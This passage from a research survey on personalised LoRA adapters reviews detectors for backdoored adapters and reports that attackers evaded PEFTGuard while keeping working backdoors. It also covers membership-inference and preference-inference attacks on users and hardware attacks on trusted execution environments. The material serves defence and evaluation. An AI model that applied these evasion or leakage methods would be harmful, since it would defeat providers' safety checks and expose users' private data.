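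In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) focused on attacks the detector had not seen. Their method also summarises singular values, but separately for many small parts of the adapter across all layers. They trained it on three attacks from the PEFTGuard collection and tested it on the fourth. The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that a malicious adapter gets a higher score than an honest one.

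| Attack left out of training | PEFTGuard, original paper | PEFTGuard, 24 hours of training | February 2026 detector | Z-PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 0.922 | 0.802 | 0.366 | 0.949 |
| Rare words | 0.946 | 0.822 | 0.445 | 0.926 |
| Sentence structure | 0.993 | 0.850 | 0.460 | 0.910 |
| Writing style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 | 0.989 |

Pitzalis and colleagues report that Z-PEFT beats the two methods they compared it with, but they limited PEFTGuard's training to 24 hours. The original PEFTGuard paper used a more elaborate training method and reported slightly better results on average than Z-PEFT's. Z-PEFT's clearer advantage is training speed, since the whole procedure took 31 minutes.

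In a related test, the February detector also did poorly on three attacks that it had trained on, scoring between 0.41 and 0.64. Pitzalis and colleagues used a version with five numbers per adapter instead of 20, which may explain part of the failure. Even so, the detector's perfect score on one collection did not carry over to another.

Z-PEFT also performs poorly on some unfamiliar adapters. When trained on a wider mixture of adapters, it reached an AUC of only 0.635 on one attack absent from its training data. On adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training, its AUC was 0.26 if it had not been trained on that variant. It usually rated the benign adapters as more suspicious than the malicious ones, as did PEFTGuard.

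Pitzalis and colleagues also report accuracies of 89% to 97% for the four attacks in the table, but they set the threshold using the number of malicious adapters in the test, which a provider wouldn't know.

An attacker who knows about a detector may be able to evade it. Sun and colleagues tested this with an attacker who had trained a copy of PEFTGuard and adjusted malicious adapters to evade it. They conclude that evasion seriously damages the adapter, but in one test 65% of the altered adapters passed as benign, while their normal accuracy stayed at 97% and their backdoors still worked 79% of the time on average. Z-PEFT and the February detector have not been tested this way.

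### A perfect score on 34 adapters

Lelle also examined the weights of the same 34 adapters. The most successful measure was how much the size of the update varied across the 196 adapted matrices within an adapter. All 30 malicious adapters scored higher than all four honest ones. The calculation took less than a second on an ordinary processor.

The lowest malicious score was only about 1% above the highest honest one. Lelle also tested adapters trained with 3, 5 and 10 false examples, too few to create a working backdoor. All of them scored above every honest adapter, and the one with 10 scored higher than the average for adapters with 20. The score may therefore reflect contradictory training data, whether or not the data create a backdoor.

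The test failed on the 7-billion-parameter base model. When Lelle compared four honest adapters with 19 malicious ones, the AUC fell to 0.65. Each adapter starts its training from random numbers, and on this model the choice of those numbers affected the score more than the false examples did. None of the 19 measures Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70. On Llama 3.2 1B, the average size of the updates separated three honest adapters from three malicious ones, but the measure that had worked on the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not separate them.

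The right threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. Lelle's threshold for rank 16 flagged all three honest adapters at rank 32 and missed all three malicious ones at rank 8. Setting a new threshold for each rank solved this, and adapter files normally include the rank.

In Lelle's tests, measures of an update's size detected backdoors well, while measures of its concentration did little better than chance. This contradicts the idea that backdoors show up as concentrated updates. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the opposite, with size the weakest of their five measures when used alone. The results may differ because the two studies tested different backdoors. Lelle's reversed a label that the adapter was already trained to give, so it may not have needed a strong new component of its own. There is no known mark that all backdoors leave in the weights.

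### When honest adapters outnumber malicious ones

Suppose a hub has 1 million adapters, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones:

0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

Only about one in a hundred flagged adapters is then malicious. At an hour each, a specialist would need about five working years to examine them all. To cut false alarms to about 100, the hub would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

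No published test is large enough to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.01%. That would take about 30,000 honest adapters without a single false alarm, more than twice the size of the PEFTGuard collection. The February detector had no false alarms among 50 honest adapters for each base model, but its true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. For Lelle's four honest adapters, the corresponding figure is 53%.

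False alarms are a much smaller problem for a provider that offers 200 ready-made styles, because a 1% rate would mean only about two. If the provider lets each of a million users upload an adapter, the same rate would mean about 10,000.

A provider can try to repair a flagged adapter instead of deleting it. Sun and colleagues did this with a malicious adapter for judging film reviews, mixing the base model's original weights back in and training on clean examples. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 7%, while normal accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 96.1%. This took 2,500 clean examples for each of the two labels, more than many users' histories would supply.

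### Blocking suspicious prompts

Another option is to use a doubtful adapter but reject prompts that seem to contain a trigger. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, do this by monitoring the few numbers to which the adapter's matrix A reduces each token. A trigger tends to produce a very large value at a few tokens. For each monitored matrix, the score of a prompt is

s = M log(1 + M/a)

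where M is the largest value in the prompt and a is the average. If the average is 0.5, a prompt with a maximum of 1 scores 1.1, and one with a maximum of 5 scores 12. LoRAScan monitors only the 5% of matrices whose scores vary least on ordinary prompts, so that a sudden jump stands out.

In tests on 75 malicious adapters for five base models, LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of the prompts that contained a trigger. Obidov and colleagues report that it rejected few of the others. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a similar approach that caught 93% to 100% of backdoor uses with a false alarm rate under 1%. But such a system checks every prompt, so even a 1% false alarm rate would block 10,000 out of a million ordinary requests.

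### Adapters trained on one person's data

All the adapters in these studies learned general tasks from public datasets. Lelle used a single dataset of prompt injections, and the others used material such as film reviews, news articles, school mathematics and general instructions. The published false-alarm rates may therefore not hold for personal adapters.

A harmless personal adapter may look unusual because the history behind it is short, covers only a few subjects or repeats favourite phrases. If the person's tastes have changed, the history will also contain contradictory examples. A detector might also mistake differences in how people made the adapters for signs of a backdoor. *TokenScanner* (2026), a study of image adapters, checked for this by training 120 harmless adapters for most of its attacks, using the same settings as for the malicious ones. It also warns that the size of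 the training set can produce misleading signals.

Matching the settings doesn't solve the problem of unusual content. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares a model's weights before and after training to find out what it learned. The paper notes that its methods would probably react the same way to a backdoor about whales and to a model honestly trained to talk about whales. The methods can show what changed, but not whether the change is malicious. Ana's adapter might contain such a change if whales were her favourite subject.

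A provider could reduce false alarms by comparing a new personal adapter with benign ones from its own users, made for the same base model with the same method and rank. Users would have to agree to this, and no one appears to have published a test of it.

Some preferences also have the same form as a backdoor. If Ana wants her assistant to answer in Italian whenever she mentions her grandmother, her adapter should react to that cue and behave normally otherwise. The provider can't tell from the adapter's weights whether she asked for this, so it would have to check her history or ask her.

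## What does a preference module reveal about its user?

A preference module can reveal whether a particular text was in its user's history, roughly what that history was about, and some of the preferences in it. An observer needs a copy of the module or unusually detailed outputs to check for a particular text, but can infer some preferences just by watching the choices a personalised assistant makes. Most of the evidence comes from task adapters and invented users, so we don't know how much a real person's module reveals.

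### Four ways for private information to leak

Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026), in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, distinguish four channels through which a personalised system can leak information.

| Channel | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | The system reads or passes on private information that the task doesn't need | Ana asks about train times, and the server loads her whole profile, including a note about her health |
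| Inference | The system works out something sensitive that the user never stated | From Ana's recipe questions, the assistant concludes that she has diabetes |
| Behaviour | Other people can learn something from the system's answers or actions | The assistant orders sugar-free desserts, and the caterer guesses why |
| Composition | Several harmless pieces of information reveal something together | The caterer combines several orders with a meeting that Ana moved because of a clinic visit |

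The channels overlap, and one fact can pass through all four. Personalisation consists largely of working out what people want, so inference isn't a fault in itself. Salha-Galvan and Xu object when a system infers sensitive facts that the task doesn't require, especially if it keeps them or uses them in another setting.

Their paper makes an argument and reports no experiments of its own, but for data access it cites evaluations in which assistants retrieved sensitive information indiscriminately. If Ana's profile is text, a server can leave her health note out of a prompt about trains, but it can't easily leave the corresponding part out of an adapter, because it applies all the adapter's weights to every request.

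Salha-Galvan and Xu treat attacks on a module's weights as a separate problem that can exist alongside the four channels, because these attacks concern the model and not the system around it.

### Was this text in the training data?

In *membership inference*, an observer tries to determine whether a model was trained on a text they already have. If the model is Ana's personal adapter, a positive answer links the text to her. The method works because training makes a model better at predicting its training texts.

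In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen membership inference attacks on LoRA adapters, ten existing and five new variants. The attacker has a copy of a published adapter but doesn't know how its owner trained it or what the data were about. An earlier study found LoRA resistant to membership inference but tried only one attack.

The new variants compare the adapted model with its base model. A model may predict a text well because it trained on that text, or because the text is easy for any model to predict, like a common proverb. Suppose the adapted model has an average prediction error of 1.5 on each of two texts. If the base model's error is 1.6 on the first and 2.5 on the second, the adapter has reduced the error far more on the second text, which is therefore more likely to come from the adapter's training data. This comparison takes the attacker almost no effort,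 because an adapter works only with its base model and its files usually name that model.

Ran and colleagues trained adapters for three base models on news articles, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions. They trained each adapter on 8,000 or 10,000 examples, with three passes over the data. The table gives the AUC of the best attack on the most vulnerable model, Llama-2-7B. Here, AUC measures how well the attack distinguishes training texts from other texts, and guessing would give 0.5.

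| Llama-2-7B | News | Conversations | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that ignore the base model | 0.735 | 0.687 | 0.689 |
| Attacks that use the base model | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Best attack after 95% dropout | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.691 |
| Best attack after leaving out two types of layer | 0.620 | 0.628 | 0.654 |
| Best attack after differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.527 |

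Dropout switches off random parts of the adapter during training, which makes details harder to memorise. Even a 95% dropout rate barely affected how well the model predicted new text. Leaving out the up and gate layers, which leak most, worked about as well as dropout but noticeably weakened the model on medical questions. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, reduced the attacks' accuracy almost to that of guessing, but it made the model worse and training 7 to 31 times slower. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, made no difference.

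The leak became much worse when the adapters saw their data ten times instead of three, with the best AUC coming close to 1. Personal adapters could be vulnerable for a related reason, because one person's history is short. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, even the most active users averaged only 56 to 960 records, depending on the task. A model may memorise so few records more easily, but no published experiment appears to have measured this.

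Ran and colleagues suggest that smaller modules may leak less. When they tested two alternatives to LoRA that have far fewer trainable parameters, the best attack reached an AUC of only about 0.55 on each.

### Why the rate of false accusations matters

An AUC averages over every threshold, from strict to lax. Someone who wants to show that a message came from Ana's history needs a strict threshold, because frequent false positives would make the result unconvincing. Researchers therefore also report the *true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate*, which is the share of training texts the attack identifies when it wrongly flags only, say, 1% of other texts.

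Attacks with the same AUC can differ widely in how many training texts they find at a low false-positive rate. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) gives results for several attacks on several models. Two of these results have the same AUC, 0.961, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, one attack found 14.7% of the training texts and the other found 46.7%. Ran and colleagues report only AUCs, so their results don't show how many texts an attacker could identify with confidence.

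Ilić and colleagues' own attack also uses the base model for comparison. It focuses on the words the adapted model fails to predict, where they found the clearest traces of training. They compared, on a collection of news articles, LoRA with ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning, texts found | LoRA, texts found | LoRA, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% | 0.553 |
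| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% | 0.835 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% | 0.840 |

LoRA leaked much less on all three models, though its advantage was smaller on the larger ones. Suppose an attacker has an adapter like the one for Llama-2 and 1,050 texts, 50 of them from the training data. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack would find about nine of the 50 and wrongly flag ten others. At 0.1%, it would find only 4.3% of the training texts, or about two, and wrongly flag one other. The attacker could then be fairly sure about a few texts but would miss about 48 of the 50.

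LoRA may leak less partly because it learns less. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LoRA reduces the leak but slightly lowers quality. It also cites work suggesting that LoRA is not a robust defence when the adapted model must perform as well as a fully trained one.

These attacks require the probability that the model assigns to each word of a given text. An attacker can compute these probabilities with a copy of the adapter, or get them from a service that reveals them to customers. Ran and colleagues point out that the commercial services they considered don't reveal enough information for such attacks.

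### A stronger observer and real emails

Differential privacy gave near-perfect protection in *LoRA-Leak* partly because of what the attackers knew. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave their strongest attacker other data from the same source to train a second adapter for comparison. One test used emails by employees of Enron, an American energy company whose internal mail became public after it collapsed.

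| LoRA adapter trained on Enron emails | AUC, comparison with the base model | AUC, comparison with a similar adapter |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| ε = 8 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

At ε = 8, the comparison with the base model was hardly better than guessing, as in *LoRA-Leak*, but the better-informed attacker still had a clear advantage. A defence that seems to stop one attacker may therefore fail against another who knows more about the kind of text. The base model in this test had already learned from other Enron emails, and Marek and colleagues found that differential privacy generally gave less protection to kinds of text the base model had already learned from.

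Their guarantee covers one record at a time. For a personal adapter, it would help hide whether Ana's history contained a particular email, but not what her emails have in common. Protecting a whole user makes sense for a representation that many people share, but in a personal adapter it would also hide the preferences that the adapter is supposed to learn.

### What was the history about?

An observer without any candidate texts can still try to work out the subject of an adapter's training data. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) trained 36 adapters for a small Qwen model on 18 public datasets covering medicine, programming, mathematics, languages other than English, and creative writing. Rane then tested whether a simple classifier could identify each adapter's subject without having seen any other adapter trained on the same dataset. Random guessing would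 be right 20% of the time.

| What the observer examines | Correct subject | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics of the adapter's weights | 42% | 19% to 64% |
| The model's internal activations | 61% | 42% to 81% |
| The model's answers to neutral questions | 64% | 42% to 86% |

The answers revealed at least as much about the user as the activations did, and the result for the weights might be chance. Rane had expected the weights to reveal the most and the answers the least. The answers were enough without word probabilities, so an observer who can question the personalised model doesn't need the adapter file. In Salha-Galvan and Xu's terms, this is leakage through behaviour.

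The poor result for weights doesn't show that they contain less information. Rane's statistics described the size and distribution of the weight changes, but not their direction. When the classifier had seen other adapters from the same dataset, it still identified the dataset every time from the weights, and 94% of the time from the answers. When Rane added adapters trained on new samples from the datasets, the rates were 100% for the weights and 98% for the answers, so the classifier must have recognised something typical of each dataset and not just particular examples.

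The experiment was small, with a cloud computing budget of 30 dollars and a single base model. The five subjects were chosen to be easy to tell apart. A personal history usually mixes many subjects, and Rane expects finer distinctions, such as those between two medical specialties, to be harder. How much a correct guess matters depends on the person. An observer who learns that Ana's history is mostly about programming does her little harm, but she might mind if it was mostly about an illness.

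None of these attacks recovers the text itself, which seems to be much harder. *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system that turns a user's documents into LoRA weights. To test its privacy, the researchers trained another model on almost 30,000 pairs of documents and weights, then had it rebuild 100 new documents from their weights. It recovered at most 9% of the documents' word pairs. A larger model did no better, producing fluent text that lacked the key information. These results are encouraging, but the researchers were attacking their own system, and the weights came from a network that generates adapters. Weights trained directly on a person's messages might preserve more.

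### What the assistant's choices give away

Many assistants deal with other people on their user's behalf. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines what one of these people could learn about the user. The observer is someone the assistant is supposed to talk to, such as a colleague or a service provider. They can't access the user's account, the stored profile or the model, and can't ask what the assistant remembers. They see only how the assistant responds to ordinary requests.

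When a request leaves a detail unspecified, the assistant may choose it using information about its user. If a caterer asks Ana's assistant to choose a menu and it picks vegetarian dishes, Ana may be vegetarian. But the occasion or a general habit of the model could also explain the choice. Choices in other situations can rule out some of these explanations, so an observer becomes more certain as requests accumulate.

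Li and colleagues tested this on four collections of personalised tasks with three memory systems, allowing at most 16 requests after the first. They scored the observer's conclusions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of conclusions that were right with the share of relevant facts the observer found. Their method scored 0.62, while the best of seven earlier attacks scored 0.10. The earlier attacks did poorly partly because several of them are designed to extract stored text, which this observer can't reach.

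Most of the information came from the sequence. In a balanced subset of the tests, using only the text of the first answer gave an F1 of 0.003, compared with 0.65 for the full method. This difference is strong evidence for the fourth channel, composition.

The researchers also tested three commercial memory services, from Google, Amazon and Mem0. They gave each service invented histories, confirmed that it had kept certain preferences, and allowed the observer three requests. The observer recovered half of the 60 preferences tested. For example, when asked about lesser-known places in Iceland, one service suggested places that were good for taking pictures, which revealed an interest in travel photography. With the personal assistant OpenClaw, the first answer revealed the preference in all 25 cases, but the researchers had selected cases in which the assistant had kept the preference. The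 results therefore show what an observer can learn about a preference that the system has stored and uses, but not how much of a whole profile would leak.

Condensing a user's history can remove private details, but it doesn't hide the preferences the assistant acts on. Li and colleagues cite a test in which reducing conversations to key facts cut the exact extraction of planted secrets by 64% to 76%, with almost no loss of personalisation. But if a short profile still makes the assistant choose vegetarian food, the caterer still sees that choice. The same should be true of a vector or an adapter, because the observer looks only at the assistant's behaviour. This is an inference, since the experiments used memory systems rather than personal adapters.

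### Why checking each answer is not enough

Li and colleagues tested three defences. PrivacyChecker examines whether the information in an answer is appropriate to share, and the Theory-of-Mind defence assesses what the recipient could do with the answer. Stateful Counterfactual Exposure Control compares the assistant's choice with the one it would have made without personalisation, adds up the differences over successive requests, and withholds answers once the total exceeds a limit.

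The table shows how much the observer still recovered after up to 16 further requests, and how well the assistant did its tasks. Each column of task scores uses a different scale, so these scores can be compared only within a column.

| Defence | Average F1 of the observer | Multiple-choice tasks | Everyday tasks | Tool use | Questions about past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyChecker | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
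| Theory-of-Mind | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Stateful Counterfactual | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The observer still recovered about 65% as much with PrivacyChecker as with no defence, and about 90% as much with the Theory-of-Mind defence. These averages imply a little under 40% for the third defence. Li and colleagues attribute the weakness of the first two to evidence accumulating across answers, so that a series can be harmful even if each answer is harmless on its own.

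Their further tests suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Removing the third defence's record of earlier requests raised the observer's F1 only from 0.18 to 0.19. Removing the comparison with an unpersonalised choice instead raised it to 0.24 and made the assistant worse at all four kinds of task. So the main weakness of the other two defences may be that they look for private content in an answer. Such a check would find nothing private in an order for vegetarian food, but the order still reveals information about Ana because the assistant would have ordered something else for another user.

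That difference also makes the assistant useful to her. An assistant that hides her diet completely has to order meals her diet rules out. Li and colleagues tried several limits for the third defence, and none of them stopped the observer while keeping the assistant as useful as it was without a defence. Salha-Galvan and Xu therefore recommend measuring privacy and usefulness together. They also want auditors to follow whole series of interactions, and to check both the data the system reads internally and its final output.

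### Whose data the experiments used

Some of these experiments used real people's words, but none attacked an adapter that held one real person's preferences. Marek and colleagues trained on the Enron emails, which real employees wrote, as a collection rather than employee by employee. Ilić and colleagues also used Enron emails in additional tests. The conversations in *LoRA-Leak* came from users of a public chatbot project, and its other data were news articles and exam questions. Rane sorted public datasets by subject rather than by person.

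Li and colleagues used no real accounts and gave the commercial services invented histories. One of their other datasets combined basic personal details from participants in an earlier study with generated preferences and conversations.

Tan and colleagues trained adapters on individual users' histories, which included product ratings, tweets and lists of publications. They measured how well the adapters personalised the model's answers, but did not test what someone else could learn about a user from that user's adapter.

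### Does one adapter per user protect privacy?

Tan and colleagues present their method, One PEFT Per User, partly as a way to protect privacy. When a provider personalises a central model through its prompts, users often have to give the provider personal data and trust it to store and use the data properly. With an adapter, the user can own the personal part of the model and plug it into the shared base model. In this design, each user can access only the base model and their own history.

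The evidence supports part of this claim. Training each user's module separately passes no information between users, and a user's history can stay out of the prompt. LoRA leaked less about individual texts than ordinary fine-tuning did. The one reported attempt to rebuild documents from adapter weights largely failed.

However, an adapter is still personal data in another form. Someone who obtains a copy may be able to confirm that certain texts were in the user's history. They don't always need to steal the file, because *VeilTune* (2026) reports that a participant in joint training can sometimes copy the adapter. The user also has to trust any provider that trains or runs the adapter. Keeping an adapter separate doesn't hide the assistant's behaviour either. Even if Ana kept hers on her own phone, the caterer would still see what her assistant orders.

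A smaller preference module gives a provider less to store and protect, but it still needs protection. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) proposes replacing each user's adapter with a code of eight numbers, which a shared component uses to adapt to that user. According to the paper's ethics statement, the codes, the users' histories and the shared components all still need access controls and privacy safeguards.

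Salha-Galvan and Xu warn against treating a guarantee about one component as a guarantee about the whole system. A provider that trains every adapter separately can promise Ana that her history doesn't influence other users' adapters. To promise that her assistant protects her privacy, the provider would also have to examine who can copy her adapter, what the assistant reads for each task, and what other people can infer from the assistant's choices.

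## How much separation is possible, and what does it cost?

A provider can separate its users almost completely, but the strongest methods give up much of the savings from sharing one model. The cheapest option is to keep everyone on one server and control who may use which module. A provider can also run a separate copy of the model for each tenant, use hardware that hides the computation from the machine's operator, or leave the profile on the user's own device. None of these methods stops an assistant from saving a stranger's false claim in its own user's profile.

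### Access rules on a shared server

If each user has one adapter, the server only has to check the user's account and load the matching adapter. The rules become more complicated when people may use several adapters, such as a personal one, one for their team and a few supplied by the provider. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for organisations whose members are allowed to see different data. In its example, a cardiologist and a member of a hospital's finance office both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist's answer can draw on patient records, while the finance office's draws on payroll and supply costs.

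The system works as follows:

1. The organisation sorts its documents into groups according to who may read them, and divides large groups further.
2. It trains one LoRA adapter on each group. The base model stays the same, so whatever the system learns from a group is in that group's adapter.
3. When a question arrives, a retriever ranks the adapters by how closely the question resembles the documents behind each one.
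4. The system excludes adapters that the user may not use and applies the best of the rest.

Applying adapters selectively is safer than instructing a model to withhold some of the information it has learned, because an adapter that the server never applies can't influence the answer.

Fleshman and colleagues tested the system with 21 websites as the groups and four base models of about 7 billion parameters. They measured each model's perplexity when completing documents from these sites. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With Llama-2, perplexity was 2.4 when the system could use every adapter and 15.2 when it could not use the relevant one. The retriever chose the right adapter for 69% to 81% of documents, depending on the model.

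To delete a document, the organisation has to retrain the one adapter that learned from it, which took up to 80 times less computing than retraining on all the data. If Ana wants to delete her whole history, the provider can erase her adapter, but removing a single message means retraining it. The provider would also have to remove copies in backups and caches, and any samples that the retriever learned from. Deletion is harder if users share parts of their adapters, as in Per-Pcs, because the provider must replace one person's pieces in everyone else's adapters.

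### Choosing an adapter without pooling private data

AdapterSwap's retriever is trained on samples from every group, so it could leak information between groups. *SEQR* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) avoids training such a component. Its adapters all share one fixed random matrix A and differ only in B. An adapter tends to respond more strongly to text that resembles its training data, so the server picks the adapter with the strongest response.

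For each input x, the server computes z = Ax once. It has already split each adapter's B into two matrices, Q and R, where multiplying by Q doesn't change the length of a list of numbers. The strength of adapter i's response is therefore

‖Bᵢz‖ = ‖QᵢRᵢz‖ = ‖Rᵢz‖

At rank 8, R has 64 entries, while B has 32,768 if the model's internal lists contain 4,096 numbers. Choosing among 1,000 adapters then takes about 64,000 operations per adapted matrix, compared with 66 million if the server computes every adapter's response in full.

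Some adapters respond strongly to everything, so SEQR adjusts each score using the average and spread of that adapter's responses to its own training data. Each owner can calculate these statistics without seeing anyone else's data, but the paper doesn't test whether the statistics reveal anything private. On ten language tasks, SEQR achieved 93.5% of the performance of always using the correct adapter, but these adapters were trained for tasks rather than users' preferences. SEQR doesn't control which users may use which adapters, so it still needs an access list like AdapterSwap's.

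Access rules stop another user from loading Ana's module. They don't keep users' data separate in the batch, the GPU's memory or the prefix cache, so the server also needs cache salts and cache keys that identify the adapter. Access rules limit a malicious adapter to the people allowed to use it, but don't protect those people. They also don't protect against a hostile web page or someone who infers Ana's preferences from her assistant's choices.

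### A separate copy for each tenant

A provider can give each tenant a separate process or machine with its own copy of the model. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the departments of a company, giving each its own model instance, document store and access policy. The design resisted 92% of attacks in 55 tests. The remaining risks came from misconfigured credentials and logs the departments still shared, so separating the models isn't enough if the surrounding software is still shared.

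Zhang and colleagues also tried erasing each conversation after use, which succeeded in about 77% of tests. A personal assistant can't rely on this, because it has to remember its user's preferences.

The hardware for each instance of a large model costs an estimated tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes thousands of adapters sharing one base model instead of each user having a separate instance. With the 14-gigabyte model and 8.4-megabyte adapters from the earlier example, the weights for a thousand users take up about 22 gigabytes if the users share the base model, and 14,000 gigabytes if each has a full copy.

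Separate machines also lose the benefit of batching. Going by Punica's measurements for short texts, serving users one at a time would cut each GPU's output by a factor of about 27. That loss may be acceptable for a company with a few departments, but hardly for a service with a million individual users.

With separate machines, another user can't share Ana's batch, cache or GPU memory. Separate processes on one machine protect her less, because they may still compete for the same hardware. A malicious adapter file that attacks the server would reach only its own tenant's machine, but a backdoor in the adapter would still work there. Separate machines don't change what hostile documents can do, what observers can see in the assistant's answers, or what the provider can access.

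### Hiding the computation from the machine's operator

In principle, a server can compute on data it can't read by using *homomorphic encryption*, which works directly on encrypted numbers. But this can make the computation up to 10,000 times slower, according to Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) in *Confidential LLM Inference*. They consider a *trusted execution environment* the only practical option for language models at present.

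Such an environment is a protected part of a computer. The hardware encrypts its memory with keys that the operator doesn't have, is meant to detect tampering, and can show an outsider which software it loaded (*attestation*). Intel's TDX protects a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia offers similar protection for GPUs.

Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, used this hardware for a case in which one party has a confidential prompt, another owns a private adapter, and neither trusts the cloud company that runs the machine. The user and the adapter's owner each check the service separately:

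1. Each opens an encrypted connection and sends a new random number.
2. The service replies with a *quote*, a statement signed with a key from the hardware that identifies the software running in the protected machine.
3. Each party checks the signature, whether the hardware has current security updates, and whether the software is the version they approved.
4. The owner then sends the key that decrypts the adapter, and the user sends the prompt. The service decrypts the adapter in protected memory and never writes it to disk in readable form.

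The quote also contains a fingerprint that ties it to this connection:

d = SHA512(p, n, K, s, ρ, w, H(L))

Here n is the random number, K is the connection's public key, ρ is the caller's role, w identifies the approved software package, H(L) is a fingerprint of the start-up log, p is the protocol version, and s is the session number. An old quote fails the check because it contains the wrong n.

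When an automatic update changed three entries in the start-up configuration, the verifier did not release the adapter's key, although the hardware was up to date. Operators therefore have to coordinate even harmless updates with everyone who relies on the service.

### What the protection costs

In the test by Li and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model took an average of 15.1 seconds per answer on a protected CPU and 0.41 seconds on a protected GPU, with the same software and the same 400 prompts. Li and colleagues also report 11.1 seconds for the CPU, but from a separate test with 24 prompts and different software, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the GPU result.

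Most of this gap comes from the difference between a CPU and a GPU, not from the protection. Chrapek and colleagues measured the effect of protection more directly by comparing protected and unprotected runs. Throughput fell by less than 10% on CPUs and by 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. A complete system that also retrieved documents from a database lost about 7%, which suggests that a provider could protect text profiles with a similar slowdown.

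Protection can slow newer GPUs less. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a speed loss of about 1% to 3% with a well-chosen configuration, but 30% to 40% with standard serving software. Protection adds about 12 microseconds to every instruction the CPU sends to the GPU, and generating one token can take hundreds of instructions. Recording these instructions once and sending them as a single package removes most of the delay. In a synthetic test, protection made each step 2.4 times as long without this method and 4% longer with it. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, measured speed and did not test whether the protection works.

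The larger drawback for personal adapters is the loss of sharing. Li and colleagues run one adapter in each protected machine. Each machine needed 29 gibibytes of memory for the 8-billion-parameter model and took about 29 seconds to become ready after receiving the adapter's key. Many users could share one protected machine, but the hardware protects them from the operator and not from one another, so the software inside would have to keep their keys and cached data apart.

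### What attestation proves and which attacks remain

Attestation shows that approved software is running on hardware in a known state, but not that the software is free of bugs or that the adapter is harmless. In the design by Li and colleagues, the user can't see the adapter, so the protection that stops theft would also prevent the user from inspecting it for a backdoor.

Attestation may not show which machine is answering. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar tested seven ways of tying attestation to an encrypted connection and found that an attacker could redirect the connection to a compromised machine in all seven. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. Li and colleagues also tie the attestation quote to the connection's key, but it is unclear whether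 their protocol has the same weakness.

The operator can also learn something without reading protected memory. Li and colleagues list attacks that count the program's instructions, interrupt it after each one, or measure its use of shared hardware. The number of network packets can reveal the length of an answer. TDX limits these interruptions, but *Obelix* (2025) notes that manufacturers regard most side channels as the user's responsibility.

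Someone with physical access to the server can do more. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that reads memory traffic with equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack extracted attestation keys from some fully updated machines, and that an attacker could use such keys to run AI programs without protection while appearing to protect them. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small device that discards some writes to memory. The processor can detect that the old data left in memory are encrypted, but not that they are out of date. The researchers used the device to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX.

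*Mior* (2026) shows that a malicious operator could use software alone to read and change protected memory or forge attestation on AMD's rival system. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that another attack, Skyfall, also exposes data on this system. Trusted hardware therefore makes it harder for an operator to copy Ana's module, but she still has to trust the manufacturer and whoever can enter the data centre.

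Trusted hardware mainly hinders one of the four attackers, the one who wants a copy of the module. It stops other users only if each has a separate protected machine or the software inside a shared one keeps them apart. It doesn't stop hostile documents, malicious adapters or inferences from the assistant's answers.

### Joint training without revealing the adapter

A provider may want to train its own adapter on data that belongs to someone else, without either side seeing what the other contributes. *VeilTune* examines three protocols for this, called SAP, PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning. All three hide the data from the provider, but they show the data owner some intermediate results of training. Because these results depend on the adapter, they can be enough to build a copy of it.

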